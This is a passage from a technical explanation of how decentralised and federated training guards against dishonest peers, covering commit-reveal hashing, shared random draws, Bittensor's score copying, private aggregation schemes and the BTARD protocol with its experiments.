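where h is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ joins strings end to end. To reveal, the peer publishes xᵢ and sᵢ, and everybody else recomputes the hash and compares it with cᵢ. The commitment is binding because nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash.

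The salt makes the commitment hiding. If the peers hash four-bit messages without a salt, anyone can hash all sixteen possible messages and see which one matches. A random 128-bit salt defeats this dictionary attack by multiplying the number of candidates by 2¹²⁸. Nobody could guess a whole update this way, but leaving out the salt can still reveal a message. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the developers of a blockchain network for machine-learning services, points out that equal messages have equal hashes without a salt. Anyone who keeps a list of old messages and their hashes can therefore recognise a message when its sender reuses it.

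The identity i prevents replay. If the hash covered only the message and the salt, peer B could publish A's commitment as its own without knowing the message. Once A revealed, B could repeat A's message and salt, and the hash would match. With the identity included, the other peers compute h(B ‖ x ‖ s) from B's reveal, and the result does not match the commitment B copied. *A Blockchain-based Platform for Reliable Inference and Training of Large-Scale Models* (2023) describes BRAIN, a system that includes the sender's address in the hash for the same reason. Its participants run a model on a user's request and vote on the result. Without the commitments, any of them could wait for someone else's answer and submit it.

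### Copying another peer's update

In training, a peer can likewise copy another peer's update and collect the reward for it. Under commit-reveal, peers compute their updates, publish commitments to them by a deadline and only then send the updates themselves. Each peer has to fix its own update before it can read anyone else's, so the most recent update it can copy is from the previous round.

*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026), a protocol for federated learning among hospitals, uses unsalted hashes to detect copied updates. Each peer signs and publishes the hash of its update, and identical updates have identical hashes. The protocol permanently expels a peer that publishes a hash another peer published first, or one that it used itself in an earlier round. Nobody has to look at the updates to detect this. But the method catches only exact copies, because changing a single entry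 gives a completely different hash. A separate test of the update's size catches altered copies that are too small to come from real training, but an altered copy that keeps the original size passes both checks.

Commitments also don't stop two peers from cooperating to submit the same update. One does the work and shares the update before the deadline, and each commits to it under its own identity and with its own salt. Assigning each peer separate data, as Lidin and colleagues do, is a better remedy.

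### Choosing what to check after the answers are in

The other main use of commitments is to fix an update before anyone knows who will be checked. A random spot check deters cheating only if nobody can predict it. In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, all peers broadcast hashes of their gradients before a random draw selects the peers whose gradients others will recompute. If the draw came first, peers that weren't selected could cheat safely. Without the hashes, a peer that had cheated could replace its false gradient with a correct one after being selected.

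The method of checking may also need to stay secret until the updates are fixed. *Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) considers peers that exchange whole models and reject any that differ too much from their own. Downloading a model only to reject it wastes bandwidth, and a peer with 299 neighbours and a model of 60 million parameters receives 72 gigabytes per round. In the paper's protocol, SketchGuard, a peer first compares short summaries of the models, called sketches, and downloads only the models whose sketches look acceptable. To make a sketch, a peer assigns each parameter at random to one of a small number of buckets, gives it a random plus or minus sign, and adds up each bucket.

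An attacker who knows the assignment can change the model without changing the sketch. Suppose two parameters share a bucket and both have a plus sign. The attacker adds 100 to one and subtracts 100 from the other, which changes the model a great deal but leaves the bucket's total the same. If the peers draw the assignment after the attacker has committed to its model, the two parameters will probably land in different buckets, and the sketch will show the change.

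The receiving peer also checks every downloaded model in full, so no model enters the average on the basis of its sketch alone. The commitments protect the saving in traffic, because without them an attacker could make honest peers download a harmful model every time. Under attack, SketchGuard transferred 70% as much data as a full exchange, and its test error stayed within 0.003 of the uncompressed method's.

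### A random draw that nobody controls

Both schemes need random numbers that no participant can predict or choose. A trusted server could supply them, but many decentralised runs are meant to work without one. Gorbunov and colleagues use a protocol that goes back to Manuel Blum's 1983 method for two people to toss a coin at a distance. Their version extends it to many peers and many bits:

1. Each peer picks a random string and broadcasts a commitment to it.
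2. Everybody waits until all the commitments have arrived.
3. Each peer reveals its string and salt.
4. Everybody checks the revealed values against the commitments.
5. If all of them match, everybody combines the strings with XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.

Suppose three peers want to choose one of sixteen batches, numbered 0 to 15, for a validator to recompute.

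| Peer | Secret string | XOR of the strings so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1011 | 1011 |
| B | 0110 | 1101 |
| C | 1100 | 0001 |

The result is 0001, so the validator recomputes batch 1. One honest peer is enough to make the result random. If A picks its string at random, and B and C fix theirs without knowing A's, each of the sixteen results is equally likely, whatever B and C chose.

Without the commitments, the last peer to send its string could choose the result. After seeing 1011 and 0110, which combine to 1101, C could send 1010 to make the result 0111. If the commitments didn't include each peer's identity, C could copy A's commitment and later A's string. A string combined with itself gives 0000, so the two would cancel and leave B's string as the result. If B and C were working together, B would have chosen the batch alone.

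The draw is cheap. Each peer broadcasts three short values however large the model is.

### Refusing to reveal

The protocol's one weak point is that the last peer to reveal knows the result before the others do. Once A and B have revealed, C can compute the result, 0001. If C falsified batch 1, it can claim that its connection failed.

The others cannot simply leave out C's string, because the result would then be 1101 and C could choose between two results by revealing or refusing. Repeating the whole draw would give C a second chance. Suppose C falsified four of the sixteen batches. A fair draw selects one of them with probability 1/4. If C may refuse once, it is caught only if both draws select a falsified batch, which has probability 1/16. If it may refuse any number of times, it is never caught.

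Gorbunov and colleagues ban a peer that refuses to reveal and restart the draw without it. They argue that this removes the problem, and it does for a peer cheating alone, because refusing leads to the same ban as being caught. But colluding peers can sacrifice a member of little value to save one with a large deposit or a good record, and they can do so once for each member they are willing to lose. The ban therefore works best when new identities are hard to obtain. It also punishes honest peers whose connections fail.

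Changing how participants exchange messages cannot remove the weakness entirely if half or more of them may be dishonest. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that every such protocol then lets the dishonest participants bias the result by more than a negligible amount. The participants learn about the result step by step, and at some step the dishonest ones know more than the honest ones and can stop. If a majority is honest, each peer can, for example, split its string into pieces and hand them out at the start so that any majority can reconstruct the string. Refusing to reveal a string then has no effect, because the others can recover it. However, a dishonest majority could reconstruct the honest peers' strings before the reveal and learn the result in advance. Gorbunov and colleagues note that an attacker posing as many peers could reach such a majority in practice.

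*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) reduces the risk by using an outer round of commit-reveal to randomise the order of the final reveals. An attacker can no longer arrange to be last, but one placed last by chance can still refuse to reveal.

Time-lock encryption makes revealing automatic. In *tlock*, Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler trace the idea to a 1993 proposal by Tim May that relied on a trusted third party. In 1996 Rivest, Shamir and Wagner replaced the third party with a puzzle that takes a long computation to solve. The version now in use relies on drand, a public service whose operators jointly sign a new round number every three seconds. A sender encrypts a message to a future round, and the signature for that round decrypts it. According to Bittensor's *Timelock*, nobody, including the message's author, can open it until that round, when it becomes readable to anyone.

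If peers encrypt their strings in this way, the last one cannot withhold its string. Peers can also skip the draw and use drand's own random output, provided that they commit to their updates first. SketchGuard accepts either source. However, the run then depends on outsiders. If enough of drand's operators colluded, they could sign a future round early and read all the encrypted messages, and if the service stopped, nobody could open them.

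### How Bittensor's validators copied each other

The best-documented case of copying in such systems concerns scores. Bittensor is a blockchain network whose participants offer machine-learning services, including training, in separate markets called subnets. In each subnet, validators score the providers, whom Bittensor calls miners, and the network pays the miners according to the combined scores. (Bittensor's documents call the scores weights, but they have nothing to do with a model's parameters.)

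The network must also pay the validators, and usually has no independent way to tell whether a score is right. It therefore pays them for agreeing with one another. Under the reward scheme in *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), validators and their backers received 41% of new tokens, as much as the miners, and a validator's share grew with its stake and with its agreement with the consensus. In Opentensor's notation, a validator that gives miner i the score w(i), when the consensus score is w̄(i), has the trust value

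T = sum over all miners of min(w(i), w̄(i))

Each validator's scores add up to 1. Suppose the consensus gives two miners 0.5 each. A validator that honestly finds the first miner better and scores them 0.7 and 0.3 gets a trust value of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, while one that submits the consensus itself gets 1.0.

The scores are public so that everyone can verify the payments. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators stopped evaluating miners and submitted the stake-weighted median of everyone else's scores. This median predicted the consensus better than any single evaluation could, so the copiers earned more per staked token than the validators they copied. If every validator did this, the miners would go unevaluated.

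Opentensor's 2024 remedy for score copying was commit-reveal with salted hashes. Validators commit to their scores and reveal them after a waiting period. A copier therefore sees only old scores, which should differ noticeably from the new consensus if the miners' performance has changed in the meantime.

The developers tested this on historical data covering about two days and 30 subnets. They added a simulated copier, a validator with 5% of the stake that always submitted the latest consensus it could see, and compared its income per staked token with the median validator's. On 20 subnets, a long enough delay pushed the copier below the median. Five of these needed a delay of 1.2 hours, and two needed 22.8 hours. On the other ten subnets, the copier stayed ahead at every delay tested. Liu, Yu and Steeves (2024) report in *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor* that, over the same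 period, lengthening the delay to about 18 hours cut the copier's relative income by between 0 and 11%, depending on the subnet.

These are small penalties for a validator that does none of the work of evaluating miners. On five subnets, the copier's income settled at about 95% of the median. Opentensor calculated that a copier would do better to lend its stake to another validator only if its income fell below 82%, because a validator also keeps 18% of what its backers earn. The copier's income did not fall that far on any subnet. The paper's proof that honest work beats copying covers only a single round and an artificial case in which the correct scores jump at random between two states, so that last round's scores are wrong half the time.

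Validators then found the weak point of every commit-reveal protocol, which is that participants can choose not to reveal. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes how validators could wait for others to reveal, then decide whether revealing their own scores would help or hurt their trust value. Under the original rules, the network kept the previous scores of a validator that did not reveal, so refusing was often harmless. Bittensor now encrypts the scores to a future drand round, when they are revealed automatically.

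This closes the loophole, but old scores may still be accurate enough to copy. Bittensor concedes that copying is still profitable if the ranking of miners hardly changes during the waiting period, and advises subnet owners to set tasks that demand constant improvement. A longer delay also creates problems. Bittensor's *Validating* warns that a crashed miner's published scores will stay high until the next ones are revealed, and that a subnet may remove a new miner before its first scores count unless the owner extends the miner's grace period.

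It is hard to say how much copying remains. Commit-reveal was still off by default in October 2025, so it ran only on subnets whose owners had enabled it. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes a company that invests its customers' stake as saying that the difference in yield between copiers and others had become negligible. The company has an interest in saying so and gave no figures.

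Opentensor considers commit-reveal suitable mainly for tasks where the true quality of the work becomes known later, such as weather forecasting. For tasks where it never becomes known, such as image generation, the working paper suggests paying two validators when their scores for the same miner agree and deducting a penalty when their scores for different miners agree. A validator that gives every miner the same score would then earn nothing.

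Kim and Park (2026), in *MAGNET*, plan a similar protocol for a network that trains specialised language models on ordinary hardware. A participant commits to a hash of its result together with a random value, reveals the result and the value after a deadline, and loses part of its deposit if they do not match the hash. As described, the hash does not include the participant's identity, so someone could copy a commitment and repeat the reveal unless another part of the system rejects duplicates. Kim and Park have written the protocol and tested its components separately, but have not run it on a public network where people might attack it. They also have not validated merging models from different machines at any scale, and they trained their own 618-million-parameter model on a single graphics card.

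### When updates must stay private

In all these protocols, the participants eventually disclose their messages. Federated learning often cannot allow this, because an update can reveal much about the data behind it, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the original examples. Yet robust aggregation has to compare the updates with one another. Adding random noise to each update before sending it protects the data but makes honest updates differ more, which increases the unavoidable error δσ².

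As a compromise, each peer in PoCQ commits publicly to both the hash of its update and the update's length in each layer of the network. In the experiments, these lengths were four numbers for about 1.66 million parameters. Anybody can use them to confirm a validator's verdict that an update was too large or too small. The validator also tests whether the update points in roughly the same direction as others, which outsiders cannot check without the updates themselves. If a rejected peer disputes the verdict, the validator must disclose the updates it used for comparison. A malicious peer can therefore expose other peers' updates by filing a complaint, though it loses reputation if the complaint fails.

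Biscotti, which Muhammad Shayan and colleagues presented in 2018, keeps individual updates hidden from the peers that add them up. It relies on secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces that are of little or no use until someone has enough of them. Suppose one peer's update has the entries 3 and 2, and another's has 1 and 4. The peers treat the entries as the coefficients of the polynomials 3 + 2x and 1 + 4x, and give each aggregator the value at a different point:

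| | At x = 1 | At x = 2 | At x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First update, 3 + 2x | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Second update, 1 + 4x | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Sum | 10 | 16 | 22 |

Each aggregator adds up its own column and publishes only the sum. Any two of the sums determine the line 4 + 6x, so the combined update has the entries 4 and 6. A single aggregator cannot work out either original update, but two aggregators could if they pooled their columns. Real updates need polynomials with many more coefficients, and therefore many more points.

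A dishonest peer could corrupt the total by handing out values that do not lie on a single polynomial. To prevent this, each peer publishes a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes the whole polynomial. The peer can then prove the polynomial's value at one point without disclosing the rest, and the aggregators reject any value that comes without a valid proof.

That guarantees consistent shares but not an honest update. Before aggregation, a committee of verifiers examines a noisy version of each update and filters out suspicious ones with MultiKrum. The peers committed to the noise in advance, so an attacker cannot tailor it to make a poisoned update look normal. The commitments add up in the same way as the underlying values, so the verifiers can confirm that the noisy update is the sum of the committed update and the committed noise. Shayan and colleagues reported that the model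 still performed well when 30% of the peers were malicious. Privacy and checking still conflict, however, because more noise hides the updates better but makes the filter less reliable.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) avoids showing anyone a whole update, even a disguised one. Its protocol finds the coordinate-wise median by counting. For each parameter, the peers start from the midpoint p of the permitted range, and each one reports whether its own value is at most p. If more than half answer yes, the search continues in the lower half of the range. Otherwise, it continues in the upper half.

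In the earlier example, nine of the ten peers have the value 1.0 and the attacker has −19. With a range from −4 to 4, the first question uses p = 0. Only the attacker answers yes, so the median is higher. At p = 2 and then at p = 1, all the honest peers answer yes, so the median is no higher than p. At p = 0.5 none of them do, so after four questions the median is known to lie between 0.5 and 1. The attacker's extreme value has no effect, because the attacker can add only one false answer to each count. In general, a range from −u to u and a precision of q require log₂(2u/q) questions, rounded up. Values between −1 and 1 with a precision of 0.001 require 11 questions.

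The answers stay secret too. Small committees of peers add them up by secret sharing and pass the subtotals up a tree of further committees. Only the total is revealed, with noise added. The noise has a standard deviation of √(N/(2ρ)), where N is the number of questions and ρ is the privacy budget (smaller means stricter privacy). With N = 11 and ρ = 0.01, this is about 23, which would make a count among ten peers meaningless but hardly matters among a million. However, the budget has to cover every parameter and every round, so each search in a large model gets only a little of it.

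Giskard is designed for very large groups. In earlier protocols of this kind, the load on the busiest peer grew in proportion to n log² n, where n is the number of peers, so it increased 225-fold from ten thousand peers to a million. In Giskard, the load grows only with a power of log n, and log n increases by half over the same range. In experiments with up to a million peers, Giskard's busiest peer sent and received nearly a thousand times less data than the closest competitor's.

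Giskard tolerates Byzantine peers only up to a quarter of the total, although the median on its own can withstand almost half. Each question depends on the answer to the one before, so every training round needs 11 successive trips through the tree, which is slow over home connections. The security proof also assumes that the attacker chooses which peers to corrupt before the protocol starts. The peers draw the committees once and keep them, so an attacker who could corrupt peers later would need only a few members of the right committee. The result is still a median, so it has the same weaknesses as any median when peers hold very different data.

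### A false answer can be committed too

A commitment fixes a peer's claim, but the claim can still be false. The attacker in the example can commit to −19 and later reveal it, and every hash will match.

Each participant has to commit to its update before seeing the others, so an attacker cannot use the honest updates to calculate the vector that would give the average it wants. But the attack in *A Little Is Enough* works without that knowledge. And if the data are public and everyone knows which peer has which batch, as in the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, an attacker with enough computing power can recompute the honest gradients exactly, despite the commitments.

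Binding a peer to a value is useful only when somebody compares that value with something else. A peer that commits to its gradient, or to model checkpoints saved during training, cannot change them when a validator asks for them later. The validator can find out whether they were correct in the first place only by repeating the work or demanding a proof of it.

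## Byzantine-tolerant All-Reduce: a protocol that combines commitments, audits and robust aggregation

Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce (BTARD) checks peers' commitments by recomputing a random sample of their gradients, and uses CenteredClip to limit the harm a false gradient can do before peers detect it. Gorbunov and colleagues published the protocol in 2022 for small research groups and companies that want to pool their computers without a trusted server. It builds on Butterfly All-Reduce, in which each peer averages one slice of every peer's gradients. BTARD replaces the average with CenteredClip and adds checks on the gradients and on the peers that combine the slices. Every peer holds the whole model and can read all the training data.

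### From the seeds to the combined gradient

At the start of each step, every peer has a public random seed that determines which batch of examples it must use. The seed is a hash of the previous step's shared random draw and the peer's identity, so anyone can work out a peer's batch and recompute its gradient. If peers drew their batches in private, no validator could tell a false gradient from a correct one computed on unusual data. If peers could choose their own seeds, an attacker could try many and keep one whose batch produced a harmful gradient. Validators could not detect this by recomputing the gradient, because it would be correct for that batch.

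Each peer computes its gradient, cuts it into n slices and broadcasts a signed hash of every slice. It sends slice 1 to peer 1, slice 2 to peer 2 and so on only after broadcasting the hashes, and each recipient checks its slice against the corresponding hash. Without the hashes, an attacker could send a false slice and then show the correct one to a validator who asked for it. If peers sent the slices before the hashes, a Byzantine recipient could pass honest values to accomplices that had not yet committed, which could then copy those values or tailor an attack to them.

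Peer j now has everyone's j-th slice and, as its aggregator, combines them with CenteredClip, which limits the pull of each one to a radius τ. A single attacker could set a plain average to any value, but with clipping, b attackers can move the result for a slice by only about τ·b/n.

The aggregator broadcasts a hash of its result and then sends the result to all the other peers. Without this hash, a Byzantine aggregator could send different values to different peers, and their copies of the model would diverge. Once all the hashes have been broadcast, the peers make a shared random draw. This draw determines the random direction used to check the aggregators, which peers act as validators and whom they check, and the seeds for the next step.

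### Checking the aggregators

An aggregator could ignore the slices it received and return any vector. Repeating its calculation takes all n slices, so a peer that wanted to check every aggregator would have to download all n gradients, which is just what All-Reduce is meant to avoid. BTARD uses a property of CenteredClip instead. Once its iterations have converged on a result v, the clipped differences between the slices and v cancel out:

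Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖) = 0

Each peer knows its own slice and the result, so it can calculate its own term in this sum. In the earlier example, nine peers send 1.0, one sends −19, and the radius is 1. The correct result is 8/9. Suppose the aggregator returns 0.5 instead:

| | Correct result, 8/9 | False result, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of the nine honest peers | 9 × 1/9 = 1 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
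| Term of the attacker, after clipping | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | 3.5 |

A real slice has many entries, so each term is a long vector, and broadcasting it would again be too expensive. Each peer therefore reduces its term to one number. The shared draw provides a random vector z, and peer i broadcasts the inner product

sᵢ = ⟨z, (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)⟩

for every slice. If the terms add up to the zero vector, the numbers sᵢ add up to zero. If the terms add up to anything else, the sᵢ still add up to zero only when z is exactly at right angles to that vector, and a random direction has probability zero of being so.

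The aggregators must commit to their results before z is drawn. If the aggregator of a two-entry slice knew that z would be (0.6, 0.8), it could falsify its result so that the terms added up to (4, −3), and the check would still give 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.

The check also requires aggregators to run CenteredClip until it converges. In the example, an honest aggregator that stopped after one iteration would return 0.8, and the terms would add up to 9 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.8. The proofs assume an exact solution, but in their experiments Gorbunov and colleagues ran the iterations to a tolerance of one millionth.

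A Byzantine peer can also lie about its own sᵢ. Suppose all ten peers have the value 1.0, and the tenth, which is the aggregator, returns 0.9. The other nine report 0.1 each. The tenth should also report 0.1, but it reports −0.9, which makes the total zero. An honest aggregator would notice the lie, because it has all the slices and can recalculate every sᵢ. When the aggregator is dishonest, the lie is detected only if a validator recomputes the liar's gradient and finds that the reported sᵢ does not match it. If another peer had lied on the aggregator's behalf, the validator could accuse both.

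By then, the peers have already applied the false update to the model. A further check therefore limits how far a result can be from the slices. Without it, an aggregator with accomplices could return an enormous vector and ruin the model before any validator checked the vector. Each peer reports whether its own slice is more than a fixed distance from the result, and if more than half report that it is, the peers run the aggregation again together. Honest peers rarely set off this alarm. If very large gradients are rare, and 190 of 200 peers compute gradients while ten validate, a bound proved by Gorbunov and colleagues limits false alarms to 1.6% of steps.

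### Recomputing gradients at random

So far, an attacker can still submit a false gradient if it commits to that gradient and then behaves consistently. To catch such attackers, the draw picks m validators and m other peers for them to check. During the next step, each validator recomputes its target's gradient from the public seed, instead of computing a gradient of its own, and compares the hashes. It also checks the numbers the target reported about its slices. Without recomputation, attackers could push the model in one direction, within the clipping limit, for the whole run. The draw comes after the hashes because otherwise any peer it did not pick would know that it could cheat safely.

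The odds of detection are easy to work out for 16 peers, seven of them Byzantine, with two validators per step. The draw selects a given attacker as a target with probability 2/16. Nine of the other 15 peers are honest, so the validator is honest with probability 9/15. An honest validator therefore checks this attacker with probability 2/16 × 9/15 = 7.5% per step, and the attacker survives 50 steps of constant cheating with probability 0.925⁵⁰, or about 2%. More validators improve the odds but take more computing power away from training:

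| Validators per step | Share of computing power | Chance of an honest check per step | Chance of surviving 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 3.75% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 7.5% | 2% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 15% | 0.03% |

These figures are only illustrative because they ignore earlier bans. Each ban raises the chance that a remaining attacker is checked and that the validator is honest. If the peers have banned six of the seven attackers, two validators will catch the last one with probability 2/10 per step.

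Cheating less often does not let an attacker submit more false gradients. With two validators, an attacker that cheats at every step lasts about 13 steps on average, while one that cheats at every tenth step lasts ten times as long but still submits only about 13 false gradients. The number of validators has to grow with the group, however. With 1,000 peers, the same share of attackers and still only two validators, an attacker that cheated at every step would last almost 900 steps.

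### Accusations and slander

A Byzantine validator can approve an accomplice without doing any work, and BTARD has no penalty for this. It relies on the draw, which prevents attackers from arranging to check one another. Accusing an honest peer is riskier. Under the procedure called ACCUSE, every peer recomputes the accused peer's gradient and compares it with the hashes that the accused broadcast. If they differ, everyone bans the accused and any peer that covered up for it. If they match, everyone bans the accuser. (The paper cites the first law in the Code of Hammurabi at this point.)

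A peer that falsely accuses another is therefore removed, and the accused peer stays. Checking the accusation delays the other peers by the time it takes to compute one extra gradient, but b attackers can cause this delay at most b times. The peers don't need to vote on the verdict, because all honest peers have the same broadcast messages and do the same calculation.

ACCUSE works only if every peer can see the evidence. If peer B never sends its slice to peer A, A has nothing to show the others. A can then use a second procedure, ELIMINATE, which removes both A and the peer A names. If an honest peer uses it against an attacker, or an attacker uses it against an honest peer, the group loses one of each. This reduces the attackers' share as long as they are a minority. For example, seven attackers among 16 peers (43.8%) become six among 14 (42.9%).

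Broadcast messages may arrive in a different order at different peers, so peers collect them during a step and process them in a fixed order, with ACCUSE before ELIMINATE. They ignore any message that involves a peer they have already banned, so an attacker can get at most one honest peer banned along with itself. If peers acted on each message immediately, an attacker could name several honest peers at once, and the group might disagree about whom to remove.

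This makes slander useless for gaining influence, but an attacker may only want to stop the run. If all seven attackers used ELIMINATE against honest peers, two of the 16 machines would be left. The argument also treats a peer with a failing connection as Byzantine. If two honest peers lost contact and one eliminated the other, both would be removed. The seven attackers would then make up half of the remaining 14 peers, leaving no honest majority.

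### What the protocol costs

In ordinary Butterfly All-Reduce, each peer transfers an amount of data proportional to d, the number of parameters. Under BTARD, each of the n peers also broadcasts a hash and a few check values for each of the n slices, so the total per peer is of the order of d + n². The n² term does not depend on the size of the model. With 32-byte hashes, the slice hashes come to about 8 kilobytes per step for 16 peers, which is trivial, but 32 megabytes for 1,000 peers and 3.2 gigabytes for 10,000. That last figure is the size of the gradient of a model with 1.6 billion parameters at two bytes each.

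Waiting can matter more than the volume of data when peers are far apart. A simple version of the protocol would make all peers wait for one another many times in each step. Gorbunov and colleagues reduce this to two waits per step by using a single random draw for all purposes and running the checks in the background while peers compute their next gradients.

CenteredClip takes more computation than averaging, but the peers share the work. In the language-model tests described below, a training step took 28.56 seconds. Running CenteredClip on a CPU added less than 3% to this, or less than 4% during an attack, when it needed two to three times as many iterations. On a GPU it took less than a tenth of a second. These figures don't include the training time that validators lose.

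### The experiments of 2022

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 16 peers. Seven of them behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked together at every step until the others banned them. None of the seven accused anybody when serving as a validator. The team tried seven attacks: reversed gradients, large vectors in a common random direction, wrong labels, gradients from 1,000 steps earlier, the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, and the one from *Fall of Empires* at two strengths.

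With a clipping radius of 1 and one validator per step, the model recovered from every attack except *A Little Is Enough*. With two validators, it reliably recovered from that one too. The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. Two validators out of 16 peers use an eighth of the computing power throughout the run, which is a substantial overhead when there may be no attack.

The team also tested a radius of 10, which clipped hardly any honest slices but let large false gradients do more damage. A radius of 1 clipped almost half the slices, which made CenteredClip behave more like the geometric median and left it more vulnerable to the *A Little Is Enough* attack. Without attackers, final accuracy was 0.6% lower than with plain All-Reduce for a radius of 1, and 0.1% higher for a radius of 10. Stopping CenteredClip early reduced accuracy. With a radius of 1, it sometimes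 needed dozens of iterations, though 50 were always enough when nobody attacked.

For comparison, the team ran the original CenteredClip, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median on a trusted server. All three failed against most of the attacks, and the coordinate-wise median did not converge even without an attack. The comparison favours BTARD because the other methods cannot ban anybody and so faced seven attackers until the end, but it shows how much the bans contribute when attackers are this numerous.

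Other versions of the experiment were no harder for BTARD. Attacks starting at step 10,000 had much the same effect as those starting at step 1,000. One validator was enough with either radius when the attackers cheated only at every tenth step, or when there were only three of them.

The second model was ALBERT-large, a language model that learns by filling in missing words and judging the order of passages. Gorbunov and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia text with 16 rented machines. Without attackers, BTARD raised the loss by at most 1.3%. With seven attackers and one validator, some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than it could have been retrained from scratch to the same loss. Recovery was faster with the smaller of the two radii.

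These tests left out delayed gradients, which had done little harm to the image classifier, and the attacks from *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires*. Those two attacks would have required the attackers to run an extra All-Reduce among themselves at every step, which was difficult to do efficiently on separate machines, though a determined attacker might do it anyway. Omitting *A Little Is Enough* matters because it was the only attack that had required a second validator.

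A larger test used 64 machines, 31 of them Byzantine, and four validators. It consisted of one run for each of the two strongest attacks from the smaller language-model test. The honest peers banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course after about 150 steps. This roughly fits the simple calculation above, which gives each attacker a 3.3% chance per step of being checked by an honest validator, or an average wait of about 30 steps.

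All of this evidence comes from small models on fast networks. Gorbunov and colleagues chose ALBERT because it reuses weights across all its layers, which keeps the gradient vectors short, and their machines had connections of one gigabyte per second. BTARD exchanges gradients at every step, which is too slow for large models on home connections. Current open runs use pseudo-gradients instead, but a validator would have to repeat many local steps for each check.

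### Why bans improve the guarantee

With robust aggregation alone, attackers can interfere for as long as training lasts. Under BTARD, each attacker can submit, on average, only on the order of n/m false gradients before the others ban it. Each false gradient does limited harm, so the total harm is finite and matters less as training continues with smaller steps.

As Gorbunov and colleagues summarise the result, BTARD reaches any desired accuracy, and if that accuracy is high or the attackers are few, it does so as fast as ordinary parallel training without attackers. For losses that need not be convex, the number of steps required to bring the average squared gradient down to ε² is at most of the order of

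1/ε² + σ²/(nε⁴) + n²δσ²/(mε²)

where σ² is the variance of a peer's gradient, and constants that depend on the loss and the starting point are left out. Without attackers, only the first two terms remain. Halving ε multiplies the middle term by 16 but the attackers' term by only 4, so the attackers' term eventually becomes negligible.

How soon this happens depends heavily on the size of the group. Ignoring constants, the attackers' term is the smaller of the two once ε² falls below m/(n³δ). With 16 peers, two validators and one attacker, the threshold is 1/128. With 1,000 peers, 100 validators and 90 attackers, it is about one millionth.

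The theorem also describes a somewhat different protocol from the one in the experiments. Choosing the right clipping radius requires knowing how many peers are attacking in each step. Nobody knows this in practice, so the proof for the realistic case sets the radius to infinity, which turns CenteredClip into a plain average, and relies on the other checks and the bans. The proof also assumes that very large gradients are rare, which is unrealistic for some language models. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore also analysed a variant that clips gradients, but their proofs for it cover only convex losses. They used this variant to train ALBERT, whose original training set-up also clips gradients, but ALBERT's loss is not convex.

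### The assumptions

BTARD requires public data, which rules out most federated learning. Peers also need to draw their batches from the same data, or the error from differences between honest peers would remain.

The protocol also requires every peer to hold the whole model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) makes this criticism of methods that check computations against a shared dataset, which it says add surprisingly little overhead but do not generalise to sharded training, where peers hold only parts of the model. In pipeline parallelism, activations go straight from one peer to the next, so CenteredClip has nothing to combine. The SENTINEL system of Dolatabadi and colleagues instead monitors how far each peer's activations and gradients stray from normal values. In one test, it flagged a peer at step 4,411, as soon as the peer began sending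 outdated gradients.

The protocol assumes that fewer than half the peers are Byzantine, because a Byzantine majority could use ELIMINATE to remove every honest peer and still have members left. The proofs allow at most one attacker for every ten peers that are not validating, which means one attacker among 16 peers with two validators. The experiments with seven attackers exceed this limit, so the evidence that BTARD can withstand that many comes only from the attacks the team tried. BTARD also assumes that the list of peers can only shrink, although a separate rule lets newcomers join after a trial period.

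Honest peers must be able to reproduce one another's gradients exactly, because a difference in a single bit changes the hash. Different graphics cards can round numbers differently, and BTARD would then ban honest peers for cheating. The language-model tests used the same type of card in every machine.

Finally, all honest peers must receive the same broadcasts. If an accusation reached only half of them, that half would ban a peer whose gradients the other half continued to use, and the group would train two different models. BTARD sends its broadcasts through GossipSub, a protocol used in cryptocurrencies in which each peer relays messages to a few neighbours. Peers ban any peer that signs two contradictory messages.

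### Use and successors

No public training run is known to have used the full protocol. In an earlier open run that its designers took part in, described in *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021), moderators kept a list of approved participants, and each peer had to obtain an access pass from a central server. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2022), in *Training Transformers Together*, invited the public to help train a model that generates images from text. Over two and a half months, 37 volunteers each contributed for at least ten minutes. They had to join through an organisation on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, which authenticated them. The paper recommends authentication, robust aggregation such as BTARD, or both, but does not report using BTARD. With only a few dozen volunteers, checking accounts was presumably easier.

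Tupitsa, Almansoori, Gorbunov and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities*, extended random recomputation to problems in which some parameters minimise a quantity while others maximise it, such as training one network to generate fake images and another to detect them. Their version uses a server, which takes a plain average of the gradients and accepts it only if most peers find it close enough to their own. The server also selects peers to recompute others' work from the previous step. If two results differ, the server removes both the checker and the peer it checked. The other peers don't have to settle the dispute, but a false accusation now removes an honest peer along with its accuser.

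In a small test on handwritten digits, with four Byzantine peers among 20, this method had the lowest error, closely followed by robust aggregation with momentum. Tupitsa and colleagues proved that the method reaches any accuracy without large batches when all peers use the same data. It was still unknown whether a method without recomputation can do the same for these problems.

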